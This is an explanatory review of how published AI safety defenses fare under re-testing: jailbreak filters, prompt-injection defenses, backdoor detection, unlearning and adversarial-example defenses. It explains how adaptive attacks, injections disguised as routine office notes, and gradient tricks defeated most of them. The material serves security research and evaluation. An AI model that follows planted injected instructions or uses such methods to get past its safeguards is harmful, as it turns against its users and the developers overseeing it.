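# Do published AI safety defenses survive later scrutiny?

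## What is a safety defense, and what counts as breaking it?

A safety defense is a published technique that aims to prevent a specified misuse or failure of an AI model. Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on vast amounts of text, then train them again to be helpful and to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. The refusals are inconsistent and people find ways around them, so researchers publish defenses to close the gaps.

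The best-known problem is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a poison, then give the recipe when the user asks for it as part of a scene in a crime novel. Defenses include extra training on known jailbreaks and separate filter models that screen inputs and outputs. A typical paper reports that attacks which used to work on most requests now work on almost none, and that the model is about as useful as before. The claim about usefulness matters because a model can be safe and useless simply by refusing everything, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.

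In a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. Instructions hidden in data that the model reads turn it away from its user's task. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who has a model score job applications, and an applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. Authors of defenses claim that the model carries on with the recruiter's task and ignores the planted text in nearly every test case. (Usage varies. The glossary of the US standards institute NIST, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also speaks of "direct" prompt injection, where the user is the attacker.)

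A backdoor is behavior that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a coding assistant might normally write secure code but add a security hole when a request contains a particular phrase. Papers on backdoor defenses claim to detect tampered training data or models, or to clean the model so that the trigger has no effect.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, specified knowledge. According to Rando and colleagues, the original goal was to remove the influence of a single training record, so that nobody could tell the result from a model that had never seen it. Developers now want to remove whole topics, such as bioweapons, while leaving ordinary virology intact. Authors usually report that the model's score on a quiz about the forbidden topic falls to roughly what guessing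 would give, while its other scores barely change.

Tamper-resistant safeguards are for models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and a little training on examples of compliance can remove its refusals. A tamper-resistant safeguard is meant to survive such training, and its authors typically claim that it withstands a stated amount. No safeguard can stop someone who has the weights from editing them, as Rando and colleagues note, so the question is whether the edits achieve anything useful for the attacker.

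### Threat models and success rates

All these claims assume an attacker, and a threat model specifies what that attacker knows, what they can access, what resources they have and what they want. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defense. They were writing about adversarial examples, which are inputs (often slightly altered images) that cause a classifier to make mistakes, and much of the vocabulary for safety defenses comes from that field. Without a threat model, they argue, a robustness claim is either impossible or trivial to refute. The defenders can dismiss any successful attack as unfair, or a critic can break the defense by directly changing the model's weights.

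Researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule from cryptography called Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, like a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates attackers by access into those who hold the whole model, those who see its output scores, and those who see only its final answers. Image researchers could limit the attacker to changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, but jailbreak researchers nearly always allow any text, so a jailbreak defense makes a much stronger claim and faces a much harder test.

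The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of targeted behaviors, on which the attack succeeds. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three ways to compute it: average over all attempts, count a request as a success for the attacker if any of N attempts works, or count it as one if any of several variants of the attack works. The results can differ widely. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that when p is 1%, this chance reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that some variants of an attack succeed on requests where the strongest variant fails, so testing only the strongest one misses those successes.

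A person or program must also decide whether an attack succeeded. This judge is often another language model. If a defense uses the same judge internally and blocks every output the judge would count as a successful attack, it gets a perfect score by construction. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, which depends on the threat model, the criteria for success and the rule for combining attempts. Two rates are comparable only if their underlying quantities are comparable and both tests measure them properly. The paper likens an invalid comparison to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

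### How 2% becomes 90%

Suppose a company trains a filter on several thousand jailbreaks found online and adds it to its chatbot to block similar messages. To test the filter, the company wraps each of 100 harmful requests in a jailbreak from a public collection. Two get through, so the company's paper reports an attack success rate of 2%. This is a static test, one that uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defense. Sending the same 100 messages again would give the same result, because the filter blocks the same text every time.

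Another team reads the paper and notices that the filter relies on resemblance to known jailbreaks, so they write disguises unlike any of those. Whenever the filter blocks a message, they reword it and try again, up to 45 times per request. This is an adaptive attack, one designed or tuned against a particular defense. If each rewording independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 45 does is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%.

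The chatbot, the filter, the requests and the judge are the same in both tests, and both figures are correct. The 2% is the share of old attacks that still work, and the 90% is the share of requests on which a persistent and informed attacker gets an answer. (The arithmetic is a simplification. Real attackers learn from their failures, and some requests are harder than others.)

Against real systems, adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that fixed templates succeeded in under 0.2% of attempts and adaptive search in roughly 5 to 9%, while Nasr and colleagues achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of twelve published defenses. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defense to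 try to break it themselves, but concede that this is difficult and slow.

### Broken, weakened, held, not re-tested

A re-evaluation is a study that tests a previously published defense. The original claim is *broken* if, under the threat model stated in the original paper, attacks succeed so often that little of the reported protection is left. It is *weakened* if the protection is clearly smaller than reported but still real. The line between broken and weakened is a judgment call. The claim has *held* if the reported protection survived a re-evaluation that used attacks suited to the defense. It is *not re-tested* if nobody has published such a test, which reflects what researchers have paid attention to and is not evidence about the defense.

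Each status depends on the threat model, as the invented filter shows. If its authors claimed to stop any user who can type anything, as often as they like, then the attack's 90% success rate breaks the claim. If they added that the company closes an account after five blocked messages, the attacker gets five tries and a 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, chance of success. "Weakened" then seems the fairer word, provided attackers can't open new accounts, which the threat model would also have to specify. If the authors claimed only that the filter stops the jailbreaks in that public collection, their claim has held, because the other team never tested it.

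Carlini and colleagues hold critics to the same rule. If a defense promises to withstand image changes up to a certain size by one mathematical measure of distance, an attack that is small by some other measure may be useful research, but it "is not a break of the defense." This rule somewhat rewards authors for promising very little. Their answer is that some threat models aren't worth defending against, especially one where the attacker is unaware of the defense. A defense can therefore be correctly listed as "held" even if what it protects against hardly matters, so the threat model should be listed beside the status.

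It also matters why a later result contradicts an earlier one. If a stronger attack breaks the defense, the original measurements may have been accurate and only the conclusion drawn from them wrong. If the original attacks failed because of a coding error rather than the defense, the measurements themselves were wrong. Carlini and colleagues think that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable mistake in how researchers apply them. A failed replication is harder to interpret. The defense may never have worked, the second team may have rebuilt it badly, or the company behind a closed model may have changed the model in the meantime without announcing it.

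Sometimes a defense's results change only because success is measured differently. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and put 50 of them to each of three models. A judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases counted 144 of the 150 attacks as successful (96.0%). A language model that scored whether the answers were specific and convincing counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers also reviewed 50 answers from one of the models and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. A re-evaluation that swapped one of these judges for the other could make a sound defense look broken, or a broken one look sound, even if the model's behavior hadn't changed.

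### Why failed attacks prove so little

Suppose a paper claims that no text will get a certain model to give out a certain recipe. This means the defense must stop every attack the threat model allows, so a single input that extracts the recipe refutes the claim. A thousand failed inputs don't prove it, because the possible inputs are practically endless. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) makes the general point that observation can show that a system is insecure, but not that an arbitrary system is secure.

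Random testing can miss rare failures that an adversary would deliberately search for. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

A mathematical proof can show that a defense works, but only for a model of the system and under stated assumptions. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that it keeps secret information from leaking. Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to do things, appeared four years later. The proof didn't cover timing. The proofs available for neural networks in 2019 were even narrower. According to Carlini and colleagues, they generally covered a specific set of inputs and gave no assurance about any others.

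Most defense papers report an attack success rate rather than a guarantee, so one successful attack doesn't refute a paper that reported a rate of 2%. A critic has to show a much higher rate within the same threat model. Failed attacks are evidence that a defense works, and the harder people tried, the stronger the evidence. If several capable teams each spend a month attacking a defense and fail, that is a far better reason to trust it than a failed afternoon with old prompts. Even that isn't proof, so "held" means only that the defense has held so far.

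Herley points out that some security claims can't be refuted. One example is "The chatbot is unsafe without this filter," because refuting it would require observing that an unfiltered chatbot stays safe forever. To their credit, defense papers mostly make claims that a successful attack can refute, such as "This filter is enough to keep the chatbot safe."

### Defenses that only raise the cost

Many people in security would judge a defense by how much it reduces risk, rather than by whether anyone can break it. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Engineers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, only a stream of text to continue, so prompt injection may never go away entirely. On this view, the sensible aim is to make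 attacks less likely and less damaging, and to be wary of any product whose makers say they can "stop" them. Böhme compares a defense to a fishing net, which is worth having even though some fish always slip through.

There is evidence that the effort needed to break a model's defenses can rise a lot. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it examined. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also records a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. The increase applies only to certain models and kinds of request. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and say they are studying only whether a defense is effective, not how hard it is to break. So a defense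 can fail their test and still multiply the effort an attacker needs.

How much a defense helps by making attacks harder depends on what the attacker needs. A spammer who wants thousands of successes may well give up when each takes forty times as long. Someone who wants one dangerous recipe has to succeed only once, and a universal jailbreak, once found, is easy to share. Rando and colleagues similarly distinguish average-case vulnerabilities, where they accept that there may be progress, from worst-case security, where they see hardly any.

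A claim about how much time or effort an attack takes also has to be testable. Herley objects to phrases like "improves security" because, if outcomes look the same with and without the measure, its defenders can always say that the right attack hasn't come along yet. He proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a difference should be visible. "This filter raises the time a skilled attacker needs from ten minutes to seven hours" is testable, because another skilled attacker could disprove it by getting past the filter in ten minutes.

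## Why do defenses that pass their own tests fail later ones?

The longest record of defenses and re-evaluations concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "truck" or "frog". Between 2016 and 2020, a handful of researchers attacked published defenses again. Nicholas Carlini wrote or co-wrote every re-evaluation from those years described below, so the record depends heavily on one person's skill and methods. The classifiers are old and tiny by current standards, but the researchers documented the mistakes unusually well.

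An adversarial example is an image with changes too small to notice that make a classifier mislabel it, such as a photo of a truck that gets labeled as a frog. An attacker who has the model usually makes one by using its gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much a slight change would increase the classifier's error. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats, keeping the total change within an agreed limit. Most studies use MNIST (small grey handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color pictures of ten kinds of object) or ImageNet (larger pictures in a thousand categories). They usually report the classifier's accuracy under attack, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

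### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed training one network, then training a second of the same shape to reproduce the first one's probabilities instead of the plain labels. This cut the success rate of the attack they tested from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They attributed the drop to smaller gradients, which distillation could shrink by a factor of 10^30. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* added a second existing attack, whose success rate fell from 88% to under 1.5%. Neither attack had been designed to defeat distillation.

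In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner made a few small changes to the original attack and fooled a distilled network on 96.4% of MNIST images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, so distillation had added no protection. Their longer study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), used new attacks and reached 100% success on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

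Distillation left the weakness in place and only hid the gradient. A classifier gives each category a raw score, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. At its strongest setting, distillation divides the raw scores by 100 during training but not afterwards. The network compensates by learning scores about 100 times larger, and they stay that large after training.

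Suppose "truck" would normally lead "frog" by 5 points. The frog's probability is then e^−5, or about 0.7%, of the truck's. Multiplying every score by 100 raises the lead to 500 points and lowers that ratio to e^−500, or about 10^−217. The computer rounds both the ratio and the gradient to zero, so the attack calculates that no pixel makes any difference, and stops. But the multiplication doesn't change which score is highest, so the altered photos that would fool the classifier still exist. Carlini and Wagner could find these photos after dividing the scores by 100 before calculating the gradient.

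The shrunken gradients that Papernot and colleagues had offered as the explanation for the protection were therefore the reason their test failed to detect the weakness. (The explanation isn't complete. One older attack kept failing even after the division, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why.)

### Ten detectors

Since classifying adversarial examples correctly was so hard, other researchers tried to detect and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors, from the first seven papers to propose them, against three kinds of attacker. One didn't know about the detector, one knew the method but not the trained detector, and one knew everything about the detector.

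Six of the ten were much less effective than believed even against the attacker who didn't know about them, because the attack was stronger than those in the original papers. One detector caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% while rejecting 28% of normal images. Against the fully informed attacker, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

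Some of the detectors relied on quirks of the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel found a statistical difference between normal and adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner traced it to the borders of MNIST images, where the pixels of normal digits are exactly zero and the usual attacks change them slightly. The difference did not appear on CIFAR-10.

The best of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested randomly switches off parts of the network and checks whether the answer changes. Their first attack tailored to it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. If they had stopped there, the detector would have appeared to survive. They worked out why the attack was failing, gave it a different objective, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the new attack needed changes about five times larger than before, though people still couldn't see them. They call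 this detector the only one of the ten that is "not completely broken", so "weakened" is a fair label.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, chose their targets more systematically. They examined every defense accepted at ICLR 2018 (a leading machine-learning conference) whose authors claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, except those with mathematical proofs. Of these nine defenses, seven hid their gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, under each paper's own threat model.

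They found three ways in which the gradients were hidden:

- **Steps.** Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.67 gives exactly the same row, so the gradient is zero, until the brightness passes 0.7 and the row suddenly changes. The attacker runs the real encoding forwards but calculates the gradient as if the steps were a smooth ramp.
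- **Randomness.** Another defense resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it. A gradient calculated for one random arrangement is a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages over many arrangements. The defense's authors had dismissed a stronger attack of this sort as "computationally impossible".
- **Long calculations.** PixelDefend "cleans" an image through a long series of steps before classifying it. A gradient traced back through so many steps can shrink to nothing or blow up. Since the cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step weren't there.

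In each case the attacker needs only a rough estimate of the harmful direction, because many slightly wrong steps still add up to a successful attack. A defense can also hide its gradients by accident. One defense that Carlini and others later examined ended by taking the logarithm of an exponential, which has no mathematical effect but makes the computed gradients unstable. Removing that step broke the defense.

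The table gives the claimed and remaining accuracy for six of the nine defenses. The image sets and permitted changes differ, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

| Defense | Images | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Cropping, compression and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
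| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

Of the other three, two fell to 0% and 5%. The partial break was Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of hidden gradients. An attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who can't, and an attacker allowed to change the image without limit should always succeed. If either of these fails, something is wrong with the attack. In the thermometer paper's own results, the attack with full access left 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples borrowed from a different model left only 67%, a sign that the main attack was too weak.

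### Why the authors' own adaptive attacks fell short

By 2020, nearly all researchers proposing defenses against adversarial examples tested them with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether the defenses had become more robust as a result. They chose thirteen from three leading conferences to illustrate a variety of ideas, leaving out any that seemed likely to fail in the same way as another. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below what the original papers reported, in most cases to that of an undefended model. All but one of the teams that had proposed the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply. Because Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to be instructive, the result isn't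 a failure rate for the field.

The attacks that later broke these defenses needed no new techniques. Many of the original researchers had tested their work with an attack adapted to an earlier defense, without working out how to change it for theirs, so it was closer to an off-the-shelf test. Others ran their attacks for too few steps, or combined so many objectives that they couldn't tell why an attack was failing.

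"k-Winners Take All" is a defense that hides gradients on purpose by keeping only the largest values in each layer of the network and setting the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the gradient is valid only for an extremely small area around the image. Its authors knew that gradient attacks would work poorly, so they also made adversarial examples on a separately trained copy and tried them on the original. They called this the strongest attack available without access to the model's internals, but such attacks are often weak because separately trained copies can work quite differently inside. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over many nearby points, and accuracy fell from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

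"The Odds are Odd" made a subtler mistake in testing its defense, which adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores shift suspiciously. Its authors sensibly adapted their attack to produce images that withstand noise, but the attack still pushed the classifier to be as confident as possible in the wrong answer, and abnormal confidence also sets off the detector. Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed for scores that match those of an ordinary image from another category. The detection rate fell from a claimed 71.4% to between 10% and 17%, and to 0% once they also allowed for the noise. They describe the original attack as having an inconsistent objective, meaning that even an attack that fully achieved the objective might not have succeeded.

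Tramèr and colleagues conclude that people can't automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. (That was in 2020. The AutoAdvExBench benchmark has since put AI agents to work on the same kind of task.)

Breaking a defense can take very little effort. Shan and colleagues proposed planting a "honeypot" in a classifier, a deliberate weakness that attracts attacks and makes them recognizable. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks and 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attack, even when it could make changes 6.3 times larger.

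Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the defense's AUC to 0.46, then to 0.02, without exceeding the original limit on changes. Carlini finished two and a half hours after first opening the code and published a screen recording of the work. The attack that reached 0.46 used the same formula that Shan and colleagues had already tried, and Carlini couldn't explain why it had failed for them. The break is "partial" because it applies to the baseline version. Shan and colleagues added more randomness and layers before publication, and Carlini didn't test that version.

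Two and a half hours is apparently typical, since the attacks on the thirteen defenses took about as long. These are a leading expert's hours, though, and other people might need far longer. It also seems easier to attack someone else's defense than one's own. Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have put a lot of work into a defense readily assume that it works, especially once the standard attacks have failed. They want authors to then try as hard as they can to prove themselves wrong.

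### What held, and why

Adversarial training is the main survivor. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as a problem with two levels:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the error and S the set of permitted changes. The inner part is an attack that finds the permitted change δ that maximizes the error. The outer part adjusts the weights to minimize the average (E) of that worst-case error. In practice, the computer attacks each batch of training images by following the gradient, trains the network on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats this on the updated network.

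Adversarial training works only if the attack used in training comes close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended in different places but with very similar errors, and none did dramatically better than the rest, though they could all have missed a much worse change. The best networks kept over 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under attack, and Mądry and colleagues published the code and invited anyone to attack them. Athalye and colleagues tried and couldn't refute the claims. They found no sign of hidden gradients, and noted that Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks for them.

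The strength of the attack used in training seems to matter a lot. Thermometer encoding was combined with adversarial training against a weaker attack, and it kept 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for plain adversarial training. Adding k-Winners Take All to adversarial training reduced accuracy under attack to almost zero. In both cases, the extra defense made the network less robust than adversarial training alone.

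The claim that held was fairly modest, since an accuracy of 46% means that the attacker still fools the classifier on more than half of the images. The claim for cascade adversarial training, the other ICLR 2018 defense that survived, held at an accuracy of about 16%, because its authors had run a strong attack and reported the poor result. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), adversarially trained networks mainly resist the kinds of attack used in training, and each step of the inner attack adds to the computation that training requires.

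### What changed with language models

In 2025, Rando and colleagues described the problem of defending image classifiers as largely unsolved after a decade, and argued that language models make the problem harder to define and solve. It is harder to define because "harmful" lacks the exact meaning that "misclassified" has. It is harder to solve because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts, which makes gradients much less useful for finding attacks. At the time, skilled people still found stronger jailbreaks than automated searches did.

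Adversarial training, the one approach that held up for images, worked because a computer could generate thousands of near-worst-case attacks during training. It works less well if the worst attacks come from human ingenuity, because developers can then mostly train only on attacks that someone has already found, though more capable AI attackers may be changing this. Results are also harder to evaluate. Testing whether a model resists further training, for example, requires searching over changes to its weights, which can be a thousand times more numerous than the input values of an image classifier.

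Rando and colleagues also consider the argument that preventing jailbreaks might be simpler than protecting an image classifier, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context, while a classifier must classify every image correctly. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. Another view is that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues accept that showing real-world weaknesses is useful, but for scientific progress they recommend narrow, well-defined problems like those image researchers had.

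A hidden gradient always makes a defense look better than it is, but noise can distort a result in either direction. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, trace three main sources of noise:

- **Small datasets.** Common collections contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some studies use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%, even before allowing for real users' requests being different.
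- **Inconsistent setups.** The same attack on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time depending on details such as how the software formatted the conversation and how precisely it stored the weights. All of these were setups that a careful researcher might reasonably choose. Without a system message, the developer's standing instructions to the model, it succeeded 47% of the time.
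- **Automated judges.** Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers. For some attacks, the success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points.

Judges' errors also make attacks that use many attempts look more successful than they are. Even if a judge wrongly calls only 1% of harmless answers harmful, an attack that never works can easily score a "success" within 100 attempts. Beyer and colleagues therefore want people to check such successes.

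Noise on this scale could easily reverse the ranking of two defenses ten points apart, but it is too small to explain the large reversals in the image record, such as distillation's change from 0.45% to 96.4%.

Beyer and colleagues explain why researchers accept these limits. Attacks on language models take a lot of computation. One common method runs the model about 256,000 times for each request, so larger datasets would slow everyone down and shut out poorer laboratories. A small test is enough when the effect is large, and 100 well-chosen questions can closely approximate a model's score on a general-knowledge exam of more than 15,000. Judging answers is difficult because language is ambiguous, no rule covers every case, and people can't read millions of answers. Shared testing software would help, but the existing tools are often frustrating to use, and academics get little credit for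 maintaining them.

The savings are smaller than they appear, because comparing a new defense with an old one may require rerunning the old one on a different selection of requests. Beyer and colleagues also mention the argument that machine learning progresses despite flawed measures of quality, as image generators did. That argument seems weaker for security, because an attacker can look for exactly what a flawed test missed, while an image generator that scores well on a flawed test may still make good pictures.

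## How have jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses fared when re-tested?

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a study in which they got past most of twelve well-known defenses. Most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The fourteen-person team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, and included Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the image defenses.

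### Twelve defenses in four groups

Three of the defenses change only the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so the model doesn't lose track of it. RPO, a jailbreak defense, uses automated search to find a standing instruction that makes the model refuse a collection of known attacks.

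Another three defenses retrain the model. StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach it to ignore commands in the data it reads. Circuit Breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to write something harmful.

Four of the defenses are filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Developers like filters because they can add one without changing the main model.

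The last two defenses rely on a secret. Data Sentinel shows a detector model the suspicious text and asks it to ignore the text and repeat a secret code. If the model fails to repeat the code, the text has presumably hijacked it. MELON runs the assistant twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary the second time. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the user's request can't be the cause, so MELON flags an injection.

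Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teaming, in which people try to break a system themselves. All four involve trying an input, scoring the result, keeping what worked best and repeating. None of the attacks was fundamentally new. For each defense, the team chose the attacks they expected to work best, then checked the successes by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the scoring program.

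### What the adaptive attacks achieved

Eight of the defenses were attacked in AgentDojo, a simulation of an office assistant that can do things like send emails and manage a calendar. Each injection is meant to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for, such as email a stranger. The table gives results for 80 such cases, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant for all but MetaSecAlign, which is itself a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B. The last four defenses were tested in other ways. A dash means Nasr and colleagues give no figure.

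| Defense | Success of static or original attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% | 73% |
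| RPO | – | 98% | – |
| StruQ | – | 100% | – |
| Circuit Breakers | 3.8% | 100% | – |
| Data Sentinel | near 0% | 100% | – |

(The 2% for MetaSecAlign is the originally reported figure. Nasr and colleagues got 5% when they ran a static attack themselves. The 3.8% for Circuit Breakers comes from Zou and colleagues.)

The static attack worked in only 30% of cases against undefended Gemini, so a defense that lowered this to 28% achieved little even on the easy test. With GPT-5 Mini as the assistant, the static attack never worked, with or without a defense, so even a defense that did nothing would have scored perfectly on a static test. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases against the same model without a defense.

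Prompt Sandwiching failed because many of the successful injections were written to look like a necessary step in the user's task, so reminding the model of that task didn't help. The filters also struggled because many injections looked like routine office notes, and blocking them would also mean blocking a lot of genuine notes. The filters already raised so many false alarms that the assistant completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with Protect AI's detector or PIGuard switched on, compared with 74% without either.

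PIGuard was the hardest of the eight to get past, and it seems fairer to call it weakened than broken. But Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the filters would still show small signs of robustness if tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

They also conclude that the prompting defenses add no robustness, but their results for GPT-5 Mini don't quite fit that. Spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks on that model from 75% to 47%, and the assistant completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. The 28-point gap is unlikely to be due to which 80 cases they used. It could still be due to chance in the search, since results vary a lot from run to run and they ran it only once per case. They expect a larger budget to defeat GPT-5 Mini as well.

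Knowing how MELON works helped the attacker, but most attacks succeeded without that knowledge. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases with no information about the defense, and in 95% with the paper and the code.

### Five hundred human attackers

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Participants wrote text for the assistant to encounter, revised it after seeing what the assistant did, and defeated every challenge.

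That 100% is for all participants combined, because a challenge counted as defeated if any of them beat it. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 tries. Three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The share of individual submissions that succeeded was far lower, though it was sometimes higher with a defense than without one. With one version of Gemini, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% with it. With another version, 9.3% worked without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. That increase probably reflects differences in skill and persistence between the people behind the two groups of submissions, since a filter is unlikely to make a model that much easier to fool. Nasr and colleagues give such differences as a reason to be careful with these averages.

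### How far the results reach

Nasr and colleagues selected the twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques, so the results can't show how often defenses fail across the field. They also warn against comparing the defenses because the tests differ. For example, a 98% result comes from a test with harmful requests, while a 96% result comes from one with hijacked emails.

The attackers had generous resources. In the reinforcement-learning attacks, an attacking model without safety training made 32 separate attempts at each case, with five rounds per attempt, and learned from the results. Nasr and colleagues defend this by arguing that security shouldn't depend on the attacker having few resources, and that a defense that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day isn't secure in the way that encryption is. A company worried mainly about casual attackers might reasonably disagree.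 That objection applies less to the search attacks, which typically needed between 13 and 46 tries when they succeeded against Gemini, depending on the defense.

The researchers tested most of the defenses one at a time, whereas companies usually combine several. They report that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, but they still recommend filters as a limited part of a larger system because filters stop simpler attacks.

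### Eight defenses for agents

An earlier study reached similar results with weaker models and a stronger attacker. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or banking software. Three look for attacks in what the tools return. Four change the agent's input by adding a warning, putting markers around outside text, repeating the user's command or paraphrasing the outside text. The eighth retrains the model on attacks it had resisted.

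The re-test used 100 cases. In half, the planted text was meant to cause direct harm, such as an unauthorized payment, and in the other half it was meant to steal data. An attack counted as successful if the agent issued the harmful command, which made judging simple. The attackers knew the defenses and had full access to both the agent and any detector, so they could adjust the planted text to fool both at once.

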